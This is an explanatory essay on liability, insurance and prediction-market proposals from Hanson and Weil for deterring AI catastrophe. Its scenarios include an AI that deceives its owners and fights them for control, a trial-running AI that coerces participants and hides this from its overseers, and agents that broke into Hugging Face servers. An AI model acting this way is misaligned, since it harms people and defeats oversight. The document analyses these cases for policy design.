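# Liability, Insurance and Prediction Markets as Economists' Answers to AI Catastrophe

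## How liability, insurance and markets are supposed to control risk

Legal liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. This compensates victims and gives people a reason to prevent harm. Economists have studied this preventive effect for decades, mostly for cars, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Some economists and legal scholars now want to apply liability to artificial intelligence. They would make AI developers pay for the damage their systems do, require them to insure against it, and use betting markets to estimate the danger. Robin Hanson, an economist who calls himself less worried than some about a near-term AI disaster, set out the best-known proposal in *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, has developed the most complete of the related proposals.

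"Foom" is the nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they can react. In Hanson's description, the system is assigned to improve itself and finds a large, secret innovation that helps with many kinds of task and keeps yielding gains. Its values change radically as it grows. The owners notice nothing, or do nothing, until the system can hide its plans or fight them off, and it eventually kills everyone. The more familiar proposals for dealing with such a danger apply before any harm occurs. A pause halts the training or release of more capable systems, either by the companies' choice or by government order. Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it trains or releases a model. Both fall mainly on the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models.

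### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. Suppose OpenAI sells a product and a customer's use of it injures a third person. Neither seller nor buyer bears the injury, so the price doesn't reflect it, and they will trade even when the harm outweighs their gains. Weil gave Filan this example in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* and drew the standard conclusion that a developer who must pay for the injury will treat it as its own cost and weigh precautions the way people weigh risks to themselves.

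A tax could serve the same purpose as liability. Weil prefers a tax for ordinary pollution, where each victim suffers too little to sue, and lawsuits where the harm is concentrated. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, noted that the state must estimate the expected harm beforehand to set the right tax, whereas a liability rule only requires injurers to pay for harm that has occurred. This difference matters more for AI, and it makes liability attractive because informed people disagree widely about the risk. Hanson says he wants a policy that does not depend on anyone's risk estimate, including his own. A tax has the advantage of also reaching injurers who would have escaped a lawsuit.

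### Negligence, strict liability and pet tigers

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Economists usually take this to mean that a company should adopt a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the harm's probability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under either rule, the money that covers the victim's loss is called compensatory damages.

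If courts judge care correctly and defendants can pay, negligence and strict liability produce the same precautions but different amounts of the risky activity. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School whose papers supply most of the theory here, worked this out for drivers and pedestrians in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. They have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to go for a drive on a whim, so they drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for those accidents too. Taxi drivers raise fares to cover them, and passengers take fewer rides.

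Shavell showed that when victims can also affect the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm can get everyone's level of activity right, because that would require injurers and victims each to bear the whole loss. Strict liability works best for accidents that bystanders can do little to avoid, such as a plane falling on a house.

American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities", which include keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists what courts consider: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is in the community. All four factors weigh against keeping a pet tiger. Much of the danger remains even when the keeper is careful, and a negligence rule gives a careful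 keeper no reason to consider whether to keep a tiger at all. Hanson argues that judges and juries know much less about what careful tiger-keeping looks like than about careful driving, so it is easier to charge keepers for the harm than to judge whether they took enough care. He thinks the same holds for foom. Existing law does not clearly support him. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* says a court could conceivably classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, but adds that courts rarely extend the list.

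### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a company's project has a 3% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would cut that chance to 1%. Under strict liability, a company able to pay in full expects to pay $3 million in damages without the precaution and $1 million with it. It therefore spends $1 million to save $2 million, which is also the better choice for society.

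If the company instead has only $20 million in assets, its owners lose no more from a $100 million judgment than from a $20 million one. The precaution reduces their expected losses by two percentage points of $20 million, or $0.4 million, but costs $1 million, so they skip it.

Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The term is sometimes used only for people with no assets, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses it for anyone who cannot pay everything they owe. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, but the injurer minimizes *x* + *p(x)*·min(*y*, *h*). When *y* is smaller than *h*, care reduces the injurer's expected payment by less than it reduces the expected harm, and the gap grows as *y* falls. In the example, the precaution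 is worth its cost to the injurer only once its assets reach $50 million.

The same gap distorts the decision to start the project. Without the precaution, the project causes $3 million in expected harm to the public, but the poorer company expects to pay only $0.6 million. If the project brings in $1 million, the company goes ahead and society is $2 million worse off on average. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

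Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence, which is a difficulty for people who want strict liability for AI. Suppose a company has $40 million in assets and a court would treat the $1 million precaution as due care. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes all liability, so the company compares a cost of $1 million with an expected loss of $1.2 million (3% of $40 million) and takes it. Under strict liability, the company still owes for accidents that happen despite the precaution. Its expected cost is then $1.4 million with the precaution ($1 million plus 1% of $40 million) and $1.2 million without, so it doesn't take the precaution. Strict liability improves decisions about whether to run a risk at all, but defendants need more assets before it produces the same care as negligence.

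### Insurance as a remedy

An insurer can restore the incentive if it charges by risk. If the $20 million company must hold cover for the full $100 million, and the insurer charges exactly the losses it expects to pay, the premium is $3 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The company then saves $2 million by spending $1 million on the precaution, just as the rich company did. Its premium reflects the full expected harm, and it can afford that premium even though it could not have paid the judgment.

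The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would cover the $80 million that it would not otherwise pay. Shavell found that a risk-neutral injurer in this position (one who cares only about the average outcome) buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one buys none if its assets fall below a critical level. This is the economic case for compulsory cover.

The outcome then depends on whether the insurer can tell if the company took the precaution. If it cannot, it has to charge the same premium either way. It will expect the worst and charge $3 million, and the company, which now loses nothing in an accident, has no reason to spend the extra million. Economists call this moral hazard. It can make compulsory cover worse than no cover. An uninsured company with $60 million at stake would take the precaution, because lowering the chance of an accident by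 two percentage points reduces its expected loss by $1.2 million. The same company would not take it if it had full cover from an insurer that could not check. Shavell thought insurers could check fairly cheaply whether a utility had installed a safety device, but would find it much harder to tell how well the utility trained its operators.

The table compares the cases in millions of dollars. It leaves out the small reduction in the assets a company can lose once it has paid for the precaution.

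| Company's assets | Rule | Expected cost without precaution | Expected cost with precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Strict liability | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 40 | Negligence | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 40 | Strict liability | 1.2 | 1.4 | No |
| 20 | Strict liability | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |
| 20 | Strict liability, full cover, insurer sees care | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 20 | Strict liability, full cover, insurer cannot see care | 3.0 | 4.0 | No |

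Even the insurer in the last row does some good, because the company must come up with $3 million before it can start, which stops projects worth less than the harm they threaten. But a premium can also keep out companies with worthwhile projects. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, for whom full cover costs $10,000. A person who does not have $10,000 in advance has to stay out, even if they would gain more than that from the activity. For this reason, the best level of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm. Shavell concluded that where insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, requiring it to hold a minimum level of assets may work better than compulsory insurance, since the owners' own money stays at risk. However, this requirement also shuts out companies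 that could pay for the harm they will cause on average but not for the worst case.

### Why damages may have to exceed the harm

Many injurers never end up in court, because the victim never learns who was responsible or cannot prove it. The discussion so far has left this out. Suppose a company causes $10 million of harm on each of four occasions and has to pay on only one of them. If it paid only compensatory damages, it would pay $10 million for $40 million of harm. To make it pay for all the harm, the court should award four times the harm in that one case, or $40 million. In general, total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay, or *D* = *H*/*P*. The part above the victim's loss, $30 million here, is punitive damages.

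American courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts would then multiply damages heavily for a company that hides its accidents well, but not for one whose accidents always come to light, however badly it behaved.

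The multiplier works only up to the amount the defendant can pay. If the company in this example has $20 million, it pays no more than that however large the judgment, which averages $5 million for each $10 million harm. Hanson and Weil both want to use punitive damages to address the risk of an AI catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue or to pay. The main dispute about their proposals is whether such damages can deter anyone.

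### Prices from betting

An insurance premium reflects one insurer's estimate of risk, which is usually private. A prediction market produces a public estimate by letting people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage by a certain date. If it trades at 7 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 7%. Someone with reason to believe the chance is 15% can expect to profit by buying at 7 cents, and buying pushes the price up. In a decision market, bets stand only if a given policy takes effect, so the price estimates what would happen under that policy. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and even for other events, fees, thin trading and the wait for payment distort prices.

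### Liability afterwards or rules beforehand

Licensing and other safety regulation apply whether or not harm has occurred, while liability applies only after it has. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between them.

- Knowledge. If companies understand their risks and precautions better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. If the regulator knows more, rules do better.
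- Ability to pay. If the harm could exceed the company's assets, liability deters too little, and regulation gains.
- The chance of escaping suit. If harm is hard to trace or spread over many victims, regulation again gains.
- Administrative cost. Courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to write rules and check on everybody. On the account in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, this favors liability for events of very low probability.

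Shavell found the existing division between liability and regulation broadly sensible by these criteria. Liability should mainly control typical accidents between private parties, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation as well. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), showed that neither tool is better in general and that using both usually works better than using one. Regulators lack information, and under liability a company may never have to pay in full for the harm it causes, so each tool partly makes up for the other's weakness.

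Frontier AI developers know far more about their systems than any government does, which favors liability, but the worst harms would exceed anyone's assets, which favors regulation. Weil gives the most weight to knowledge. He told Filan that even the leading companies do not yet know how to build safe systems, so a government cannot write down the steps, and the companies should carry the burden of finding them. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that regulators lack expertise, but they give more weight to the limits on what a company can pay and the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular model. If they had to choose, they would choose regulation, with liability as a stopgap until it arrives and a supplement afterwards. Weil does not reject safety rules, but he wants any statute that creates them to preserve the right to sue.

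## Hanson's proposal to make developers pay for runaway AI

Hanson offers foom liability as a compromise between people who disagree about the danger. He favors what he calls robust policies, which should raise total welfare across a wide range of assumptions. A robust policy on foom would help a lot if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. A six-month pause fails this test because it delays useful products whether or not the danger is real. A rule that charges developers extra for one kind of accident costs them little if that kind of accident hardly ever happens. When a reader worried that the rule would slow new technology, Hanson replied that if near misses are rare, lawsuits over them will be rare too, and the effect on the industry will be modest. Someone who puts the chance of foom at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a million could therefore back the same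 law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in foom, conceded that such a law might help if it were enforced worldwide.

### From one catastrophe to many near misses

In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson breaks the foom scenario into a chain of developments. He later lists eight conditions for a court to look for after an accident. Most of the items in the two lists correspond.

| What foom requires | Condition a court would count |
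|---|---|
| The owners assign the system to improve itself | Self-improving |
| It finds an innovation that is secret and unusually large | None |
| The innovation helps with a very wide range of tasks | Wide scope of tasks |
| Rapid gains continue over many orders of magnitude | None |
| The system becomes an agent with a wide scope of values and actions | Agentic |
| Its values change radically as it grows | Values changing greatly |
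| The owners notice nothing of concern, or do nothing about it | Negligent owner monitoring |
| It becomes able to hide its plans and actions, or... | Intentional deception |
| ...to take control of itself and resist opposition | Fighting its owners for self-control |
| None | Stealing non-owner property |

The court's list leaves out the size, secrecy and speed of the innovation, although these distinguish foom from slower ways of losing control. Secrecy matters because if rivals could copy the innovation, no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. If the same conditions contributed, a developer whose system went wrong over three years would owe as much as one whose system went wrong over a weekend. The omission may be sensible, since a court can establish that a theft occurred more easily than how fast a system's abilities grew.

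Because the scenario is so specific, Hanson thinks it plausible that for every catastrophe there are many near misses, in which most of the steps occur but at least one fails. The system might try to hide its plans and get caught, or try to seize control and lose. It might also succeed at both but be too limited to do existential damage. If owners must pay for these accidents, and pay more for those closer to catastrophe, they will take precautions that also guard against the catastrophe itself.

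Hanson's argument depends on near misses being more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires eight independent things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance. All eight go wrong once in 256 cases, while exactly seven go wrong eight times as often and exactly six 28 times as often. If each has a 90% chance instead, all eight go wrong in 43% of cases and exactly seven in only 38%, so catastrophe is more common than the closest near miss. Hanson therefore needs several of these failures to be far from certain. He also needs them to be fairly independent, which a person who expects foom can deny, because a system clever enough to deceive its owners might also be clever enough to wait until it was sure to win.

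In September 2019, Hanson said in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. He thought it was too early to put much effort into the risk, since people would know more about the problem later. Foom liability also relies on such warning signs, and it requires some of them to be accidents whose victims can sue.

### The formula

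Hanson would make liability for these accidents strict, for the same reason he gives for pet tigers. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for the same rule for advanced AI, mainly because its safeguards are bound to be imperfect and some danger would remain however careful the developer was. He adds that judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Hanson's proposal loses part of this advantage because one of his eight conditions is negligent monitoring, which would require a court to judge the owner's care.

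The damages follow from a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. N is how many of the eight conditions contributed to the harm. Lawmakers choose M, a sum of money greater than zero, and F, a number greater than one.

If an accident does $5 million of harm (H) and the law sets M at $10 million, the developer owes their sum, $15 million, multiplied by F once for each condition.

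| Conditions that contributed (N) | F = 1.1 | F = 2 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.5 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $120 million | $960 million |
| 5 | $24 million | $480 million | $15.4 billion |
| 8 | $32 million | $3.84 billion | $983 billion |

Doubling F from 2 to 4 multiplies the damages by 8 when three conditions contributed and by 256 when all eight did. A lawmaker who thinks foom is unrealistic can vote for F = 1.1, which would put little burden on developers but also give little protection against foom.

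Each value of F implies a certain extinction risk. Filan, in his interview with Weil, said that American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. An expected loss of $983 billion then corresponds to about a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction, and $3.84 billion to about 1 in 21 million. Lawmakers who argue over F = 2 and F = 4 are in effect arguing over how dangerous the closest misses are, so choosing F brings back the risk estimates that Hanson wanted to keep out of policy. He is fairly open about this, and writes that people who accept a cautious policy of this sort could confine their argument to the values of M and F. That is still some progress if the alternative is arguing over whether to have any policy at all.

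M matters most when the damage is small. A system that tries to take control from its owners and fails might do only $10,000 of damage. With F = 4 and three conditions met, the developer would owe $640,000 if M were zero, and about $641 million if M were $10 million.

Few companies could pay the larger sums in the table, so most developers would be judgment-proof. Hanson therefore adds compulsory insurance, so that anyone at substantial risk of liability must prove beforehand that they could pay, though he doesn't say how much cover the law should require. Insurance raises the limit on what a developer can pay but doesn't remove it, and Weil told Filan that policies now tend to top out at around $10 billion. With F = 4, an accident in which five conditions contributed costs more than that. A developer with $10 billion of cover and little money of its own has no financial reason to prefer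 a five-condition accident to an eight-condition one, although Hanson wanted the penalty to keep rising as the miss got closer. With F = 2, all the awards in the table are below $10 billion, but the closest miss costs only 1/256 as much as with F = 4.

### What counts as a near miss, and who gets the money

Hanson's rule does not cover near misses in the aviation sense, which are incidents in which nobody gets hurt. When a reader asked what would make a near miss actionable, he answered that a near miss is any event in which A hurts B, A had a duty to avoid the hurt, an AI mediated it and at least one of the eight conditions was present. So a developer owes nothing if it catches its own system trying to escape before the system has harmed any outsider.

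That rewards a developer for catching the problem early. But once its system has harmed an outsider, a developer facing a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong reason to hide the system's role. Some accidents will be traced to the developer anyway, and because it can't know beforehand which ones, it still has a reason to prevent them all.

Hanson's answer to the reader also covers far more than the failed takeovers he gives as examples in the post. Ordinary commercial AI agents are already agentic and handle a wide range of tasks. Suppose one mistakenly deletes a client's records, causing $5,000 of damage, and a court finds that both features contributed. With M at $10 million and F at 4, the developer owes about $160 million. Accidents like this will happen however unlikely foom is, so someone who thinks the risk is low can't assume the policy would be cheap. Lawmakers could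 mostly fix this by setting M at a few thousand dollars, but then the failed escape that did $10,000 of damage would cost its developer around a million dollars, which a large company would barely notice.

In June 2024 Hanson added a note to the post saying that the victims should get not much more than D, and that the rest of the damages should go to a "much more diffuse recipient". He presumably meant H, the victims' own loss, because D is the whole sum owed and would leave nothing for anyone else. On that reading, if a court awarded $960 million for $5 million of harm, the victims would get a little over $5 million and the remainder might go to, say, the national treasury. Hanson gives no reason for the change, but an obvious one is that people who could collect 192 times their loss might put themselves in the way of an accident, or stage one.

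The change also has a drawback. Proving that a system intentionally deceived its owners may take years of expert work, and victims who can recover only their own losses have little reason to pay for it. Elsewhere Hanson has proposed bounties for whoever proves an offence, which might provide the missing incentive. He does not appear to have published a revised version of foom liability in 2025 or 2026.

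### Weil's criticism of the formula

Weil cites Hanson's post in his own paper on AI liability, and Filan knew of no earlier scheme like theirs. Weil had also discussed the formula with Hanson, who, according to Weil, wanted it in order to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil concedes that juries set many awards, such as those for pain and suffering, by a process that outsiders can't inspect, but he thinks Hanson's formula would restrain them less than it seems to.

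Weil finds the exponent arbitrary. Hanson gives no evidence that each condition multiplies the danger, or that a fourth multiplies it by as much as a second. Weil also doubts that all eight conditions deserve equal weight. Stealing a stranger's password to finish a task adds as much to N as fighting the system's owners for control. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree, but a court would have to count each as either one or zero. Weil's example is a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving".

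The formula leaves the jury much of its discretion but concentrates it in these few yes-or-no decisions. Because of the exponent, each decision has a large effect on the award. In the example with F = 4, a jury that finds a fourth condition raises the award from $960 million to $3.84 billion. If three of the eight conditions are open to argument, the largest defensible award is 64 times the smallest.

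Lawyers would also fight over what counts as one accident. Suppose a system does a total of $5 million of harm in two cities and six conditions contributed, three in each city. With M at $10 million and F at 4, the developer owes about $61 billion if the court treats this as one accident. If the developer persuades the court that there were two accidents, each with half the harm and three conditions, it owes a total of $1.6 billion.

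As a compromise, Filan suggested that experts spend a year designing a better formula that juries could apply almost mechanically, giving up some accuracy for predictability. Weil thought this would be valuable but that nobody yet knew how to do it. He said judges were unlikely to order juries to follow a formula, so in an ordinary lawsuit an expert witness would present it and the jury would be free to reject it. He added that a legislature could make it binding by statute.

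Filan compared a binding formula to mandatory minimum sentences, which he thought judges tended to dislike. Weil agreed that such sentences are crude. He said that discretion lets a court respond to details that the drafters of a rule never considered, but also allows noise and bias.

Weil's objections are stronger against the exponent and the checklist than against the idea of a fixed schedule of penalties. A statute could give more weight to fighting for control than to stealing a password, and replace "self-improving" with something a court can establish, such as whether the system had altered its own code. Weil prefers to base the penalty directly on what matters, the harm that the developer risked, even though a jury will find it hard to estimate.

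### Other economists who doubt AI doom

Few other economists who are sceptical of AI doom seem to have proposed liability, capital or insurance rules for it. Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, has mostly challenged the pessimists. According to *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* in the Hindustan Times, he wants them to back their forecasts with financial trades, since fear of a catastrophe should move markets before one happens. Their colleague Alex Tabarrok once called such a bet "a tax on bullshit". Such trades would test how firmly people believe their forecasts but would not make developers pay for anything.

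Others have called for liability more loudly in 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complained that people on the technology-friendly libertarian right had begun to present liability as an argument against regulation. He cited an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks, another investor, had circulated. Marcus also wants liability, but he doesn't think it is an argument against regulation. National Memo's *If Tech Bro Sam Altman 'Drives Drunk,' Let Him Face Criminal Prosecution* focuses on disasters more likely than extinction, such as a hacked traffic system that causes crashes. It calls for full liability for the companies and possible prison for the people who run them. Unlike damages, prison could deter an executive whose company is judgment-proof.

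Cowen came closest to a proposal of his own in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay written with Pearson. A month earlier, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cowen and Pearson point out that a victim of that attack would know whom to sue. They are interested in agents that nobody can trace to an accountable owner, perhaps because the creator has died or the formal owner is an empty shell company. They ask whether the law could make such agents hold money that a court could take, much as American law has made banks hold more capital since the 2008 financial crisis.

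The scheme works only if an agent keeps one identity over time, cares about money and can't put its money out of a court's reach. Since nobody can order an untraceable agent to register, Cowen and Pearson would require the businesses it needs, such as companies that rent out computing power, to refuse any agent without registration and capital. An agent that could not afford enough capital might buy insurance instead. But insurers have to base premiums on past losses, and an agent that can drop its legal identity can also escape its accident record.

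Cowen and Pearson call all this an exploratory test and say they are not recommending it. They expect the threat of losing money to work on agents that mostly behave well but sometimes cut corners, as a speeding fine works on most drivers. They doubt it would improve the behavior of a misaligned agent, and the system in Hanson's scenario is an extreme example of one. Hanson's rule suits this case better because it puts the owners' money at risk while they still control the system and can respond.

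In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, another economist, Broughel, defended acting through the businesses that agents depend on and suggested a simpler charge, a small fee on each transaction. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so spammers send millions. A penny per message would stop them, but there is no place to collect it. Agents, however, already pay for computing power and move money through companies that could collect the fee. Ordinary users would hardly notice it, but an operation that depended on millions of transactions would become too expensive to run. Broughel accepts that fully untethered agents would mostly escape both the fee and the capital requirement, since they could use private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency.

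## Weil's proposal to charge payable accidents for the catastrophes they risked

Broughel's fee would fall on careful and careless agents alike, but Gabriel Weil wants the amount a developer pays to depend on how dangerous its own system was. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes changes to American law with three main parts. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that results from training and deploying advanced models. They would have to carry insurance, and more of it as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. If a system did harm the developer could pay for, but in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. The notice for Weil's February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*,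 lists the same three parts.

Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected harm to the world's eight billion people is $80 billion. The developer's owners would die too, but they stand to lose far less than everyone put together, so they deploy the system. Compensatory damages wouldn't deter them, because nobody would be left to sue. If they expected $80 billion in punitive damages, they would drop the project or, as Weil hopes, wait six months until researchers had better tools for understanding the model.

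### Strict liability for advanced models

Courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases, such as whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was speeding or drunk. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer skipped an established precaution but not whether it should have deployed a model that nobody understood well. If a developer did all the usual testing, and a criminal then got around the model's safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak.

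Product liability, the body of law on defective goods, wouldn't add much. Courts usually treat software as a service rather than a product, and in design cases the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If nobody yet knows how to build a safe system, the plaintiff can't point to one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the same problem. If an OpenAI employee had broken into the servers to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. But the law doesn't treat AI agents as employees, or as persons who can commit torts (civil wrongs). Weil concluded in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was unreasonable to weaken the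 models' safeguards for a test, but the test may have been worth the risk given what OpenAI knew at the time. Everything else favored a lawsuit, since OpenAI had admitted its role, had described the weakened safeguards in a blog post and could afford to pay.

Weil thinks advanced AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping pet tigers or using explosives, but he doesn't expect judges to agree by default. In a July 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he said it would seem weird to them to treat a branch of software development this way. He has also worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York. His interviewer said they would make a developer strictly liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and if neither the user nor any company in between had intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. This would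 cover a model that goes wrong by itself, but not one that helps a terrorist carry out his plan.

One company may train an AI system's base model, another may adapt it and a third may sell it. Weil told Filan that a victim could potentially sue all of them. Any company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would face strict liability, while the others would be liable only if they were negligent. In most states, the victim could collect the full damages from any liable company that had the money, and that company could then recover part of the sum from the other liable companies.

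### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil would have the regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover, instead of making a yes-or-no decision on a license. The developer could deploy the model if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough capital. Weil wants insurers involved partly because some executives don't believe in catastrophic risk, so the prospect of damages for it won't worry them. They would still have to persuade an insurer, which tries to avoid selling policies that lose money. An insurance requirement needs liability behind it, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a group advising California, whose draft had suggested that insurance could work without liability.

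The size of punitive damages also depends on how much insurance is available. They have to cover the risk of any harm larger than a developer can insure, because compensatory damages can handle the rest. Weil's paper put the insurable limit at $1 trillion, far above the roughly $10 billion of current policies. Weil suggested to Filan that courts start with a low limit and raise it for any company that can prove it has more cover. If a developer buys a $100 billion policy, its punitive damages would include only the risk of harms above $100 billion.

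### The damages formula

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug makes some participants very ill, and they sue. The developer is lucky, because a system with longer-term goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do much more damage.

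Weil (2024) gives a numerical example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, and each participant receives an equal share of that amount, $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

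Accidents differ in how closely they are related to the catastrophe, and Weil's formula takes this into account. He gives it in a post for technical researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that nobody could collect damages for. In the clinical trial it is $2 billion.
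- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far preventing this injury would also have prevented a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
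- EA is the average of these elasticities over all the payable harms.

Suppose the system in the clinical trial also made arithmetic errors in dosing, which caused another $10 million of harm. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1, and precautions against arithmetic errors have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Each group of victims suffered half of the payable harm, so the deceived participants share $2 billion × ½ × 1/0.6, or about $1.67 billion, and the victims of the arithmetic errors share about $330 million.

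The total is still $2 billion. If the developer fixes the arithmetic, it saves the $10 million in compensatory damages but reduces its punitive damages only as far as the fix reduces N. Weil designed the formula so that a developer that makes a catastrophe less likely owes less in punitive damages, even if the number of payable accidents stays the same.

But the weights are relative, so they divide N among the victims without changing the total. If every payable accident had an elasticity of 0.01, EP/EA would still average 1, and the developer would owe all of N for accidents that had almost nothing to do with the catastrophe. It would have a strong reason to prevent those accidents and little reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil would award punitive damages only for accidents that correlate with the uninsurable risk, which should exclude the worst of these cases. But he accepts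 that a developer that eliminated all payable accidents would escape punitive damages, even if N stayed the same.

### How large the awards become

Weil suggested illustrative odds to Filan: a 1 in 10,000 chance that a system kills a million people and a one-in-a-million chance that it causes human extinction. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, so the first risk is worth $1 billion. The second is worth $80 billion, as in his earlier example, so N is $81 billion. Courts would currently arrive at a lower figure, because damages for a death tend to be lower than the value regulators put on a life. This is largely because damages leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, which Weil wants to change too.

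The award for each accident depends on how many payable accidents the developer could expect. The table assumes that all these accidents do the same harm and have the same elasticity.

| Payable accidents expected from the system | Punitive damages per accident |
|---|---|
| 100 | $810 million |
| 10 | $8.1 billion |
| 1 | $81 billion |
| 0.1 (a one-in-ten chance of one accident) | $810 billion |
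| 0.01 | $8.1 trillion |

A developer with $10 billion of insurance cover and few other assets could pay only the first two awards. Even the $1 trillion that Weil assumed in his paper wouldn't cover the last award. A developer that can't pay an award in full is judgment-proof against the punitive damages too. Weil also expects companies to withdraw a system once it proves to be misaligned, which makes ten accidents from one system unlikely.

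Weil's post is unclear about how to calculate damages for the rare accidents in the lower rows. He defines CT as the payable harm *expected* from the defendant's conduct, but then says courts could mostly count the harm the system actually did. Suppose the clinical-trial disaster had a one-in-ten chance of happening. If the court divides by the actual harm, the award is $2 billion, so the developer's expected payment before the accident was a tenth of that, or $200 million. For the expected payment to be $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion.

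In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives a rule of thumb for how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a developer can insure. With $10 billion of insurance, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. If only ten near misses occur per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. By the same arithmetic, covering extinction would take eight million near misses per extinction with $10 billion of insurance, and 80,000 with $1 trillion. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems beforehand, as the FDA does with drugs.

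### Putting a number on an unrealized catastrophe

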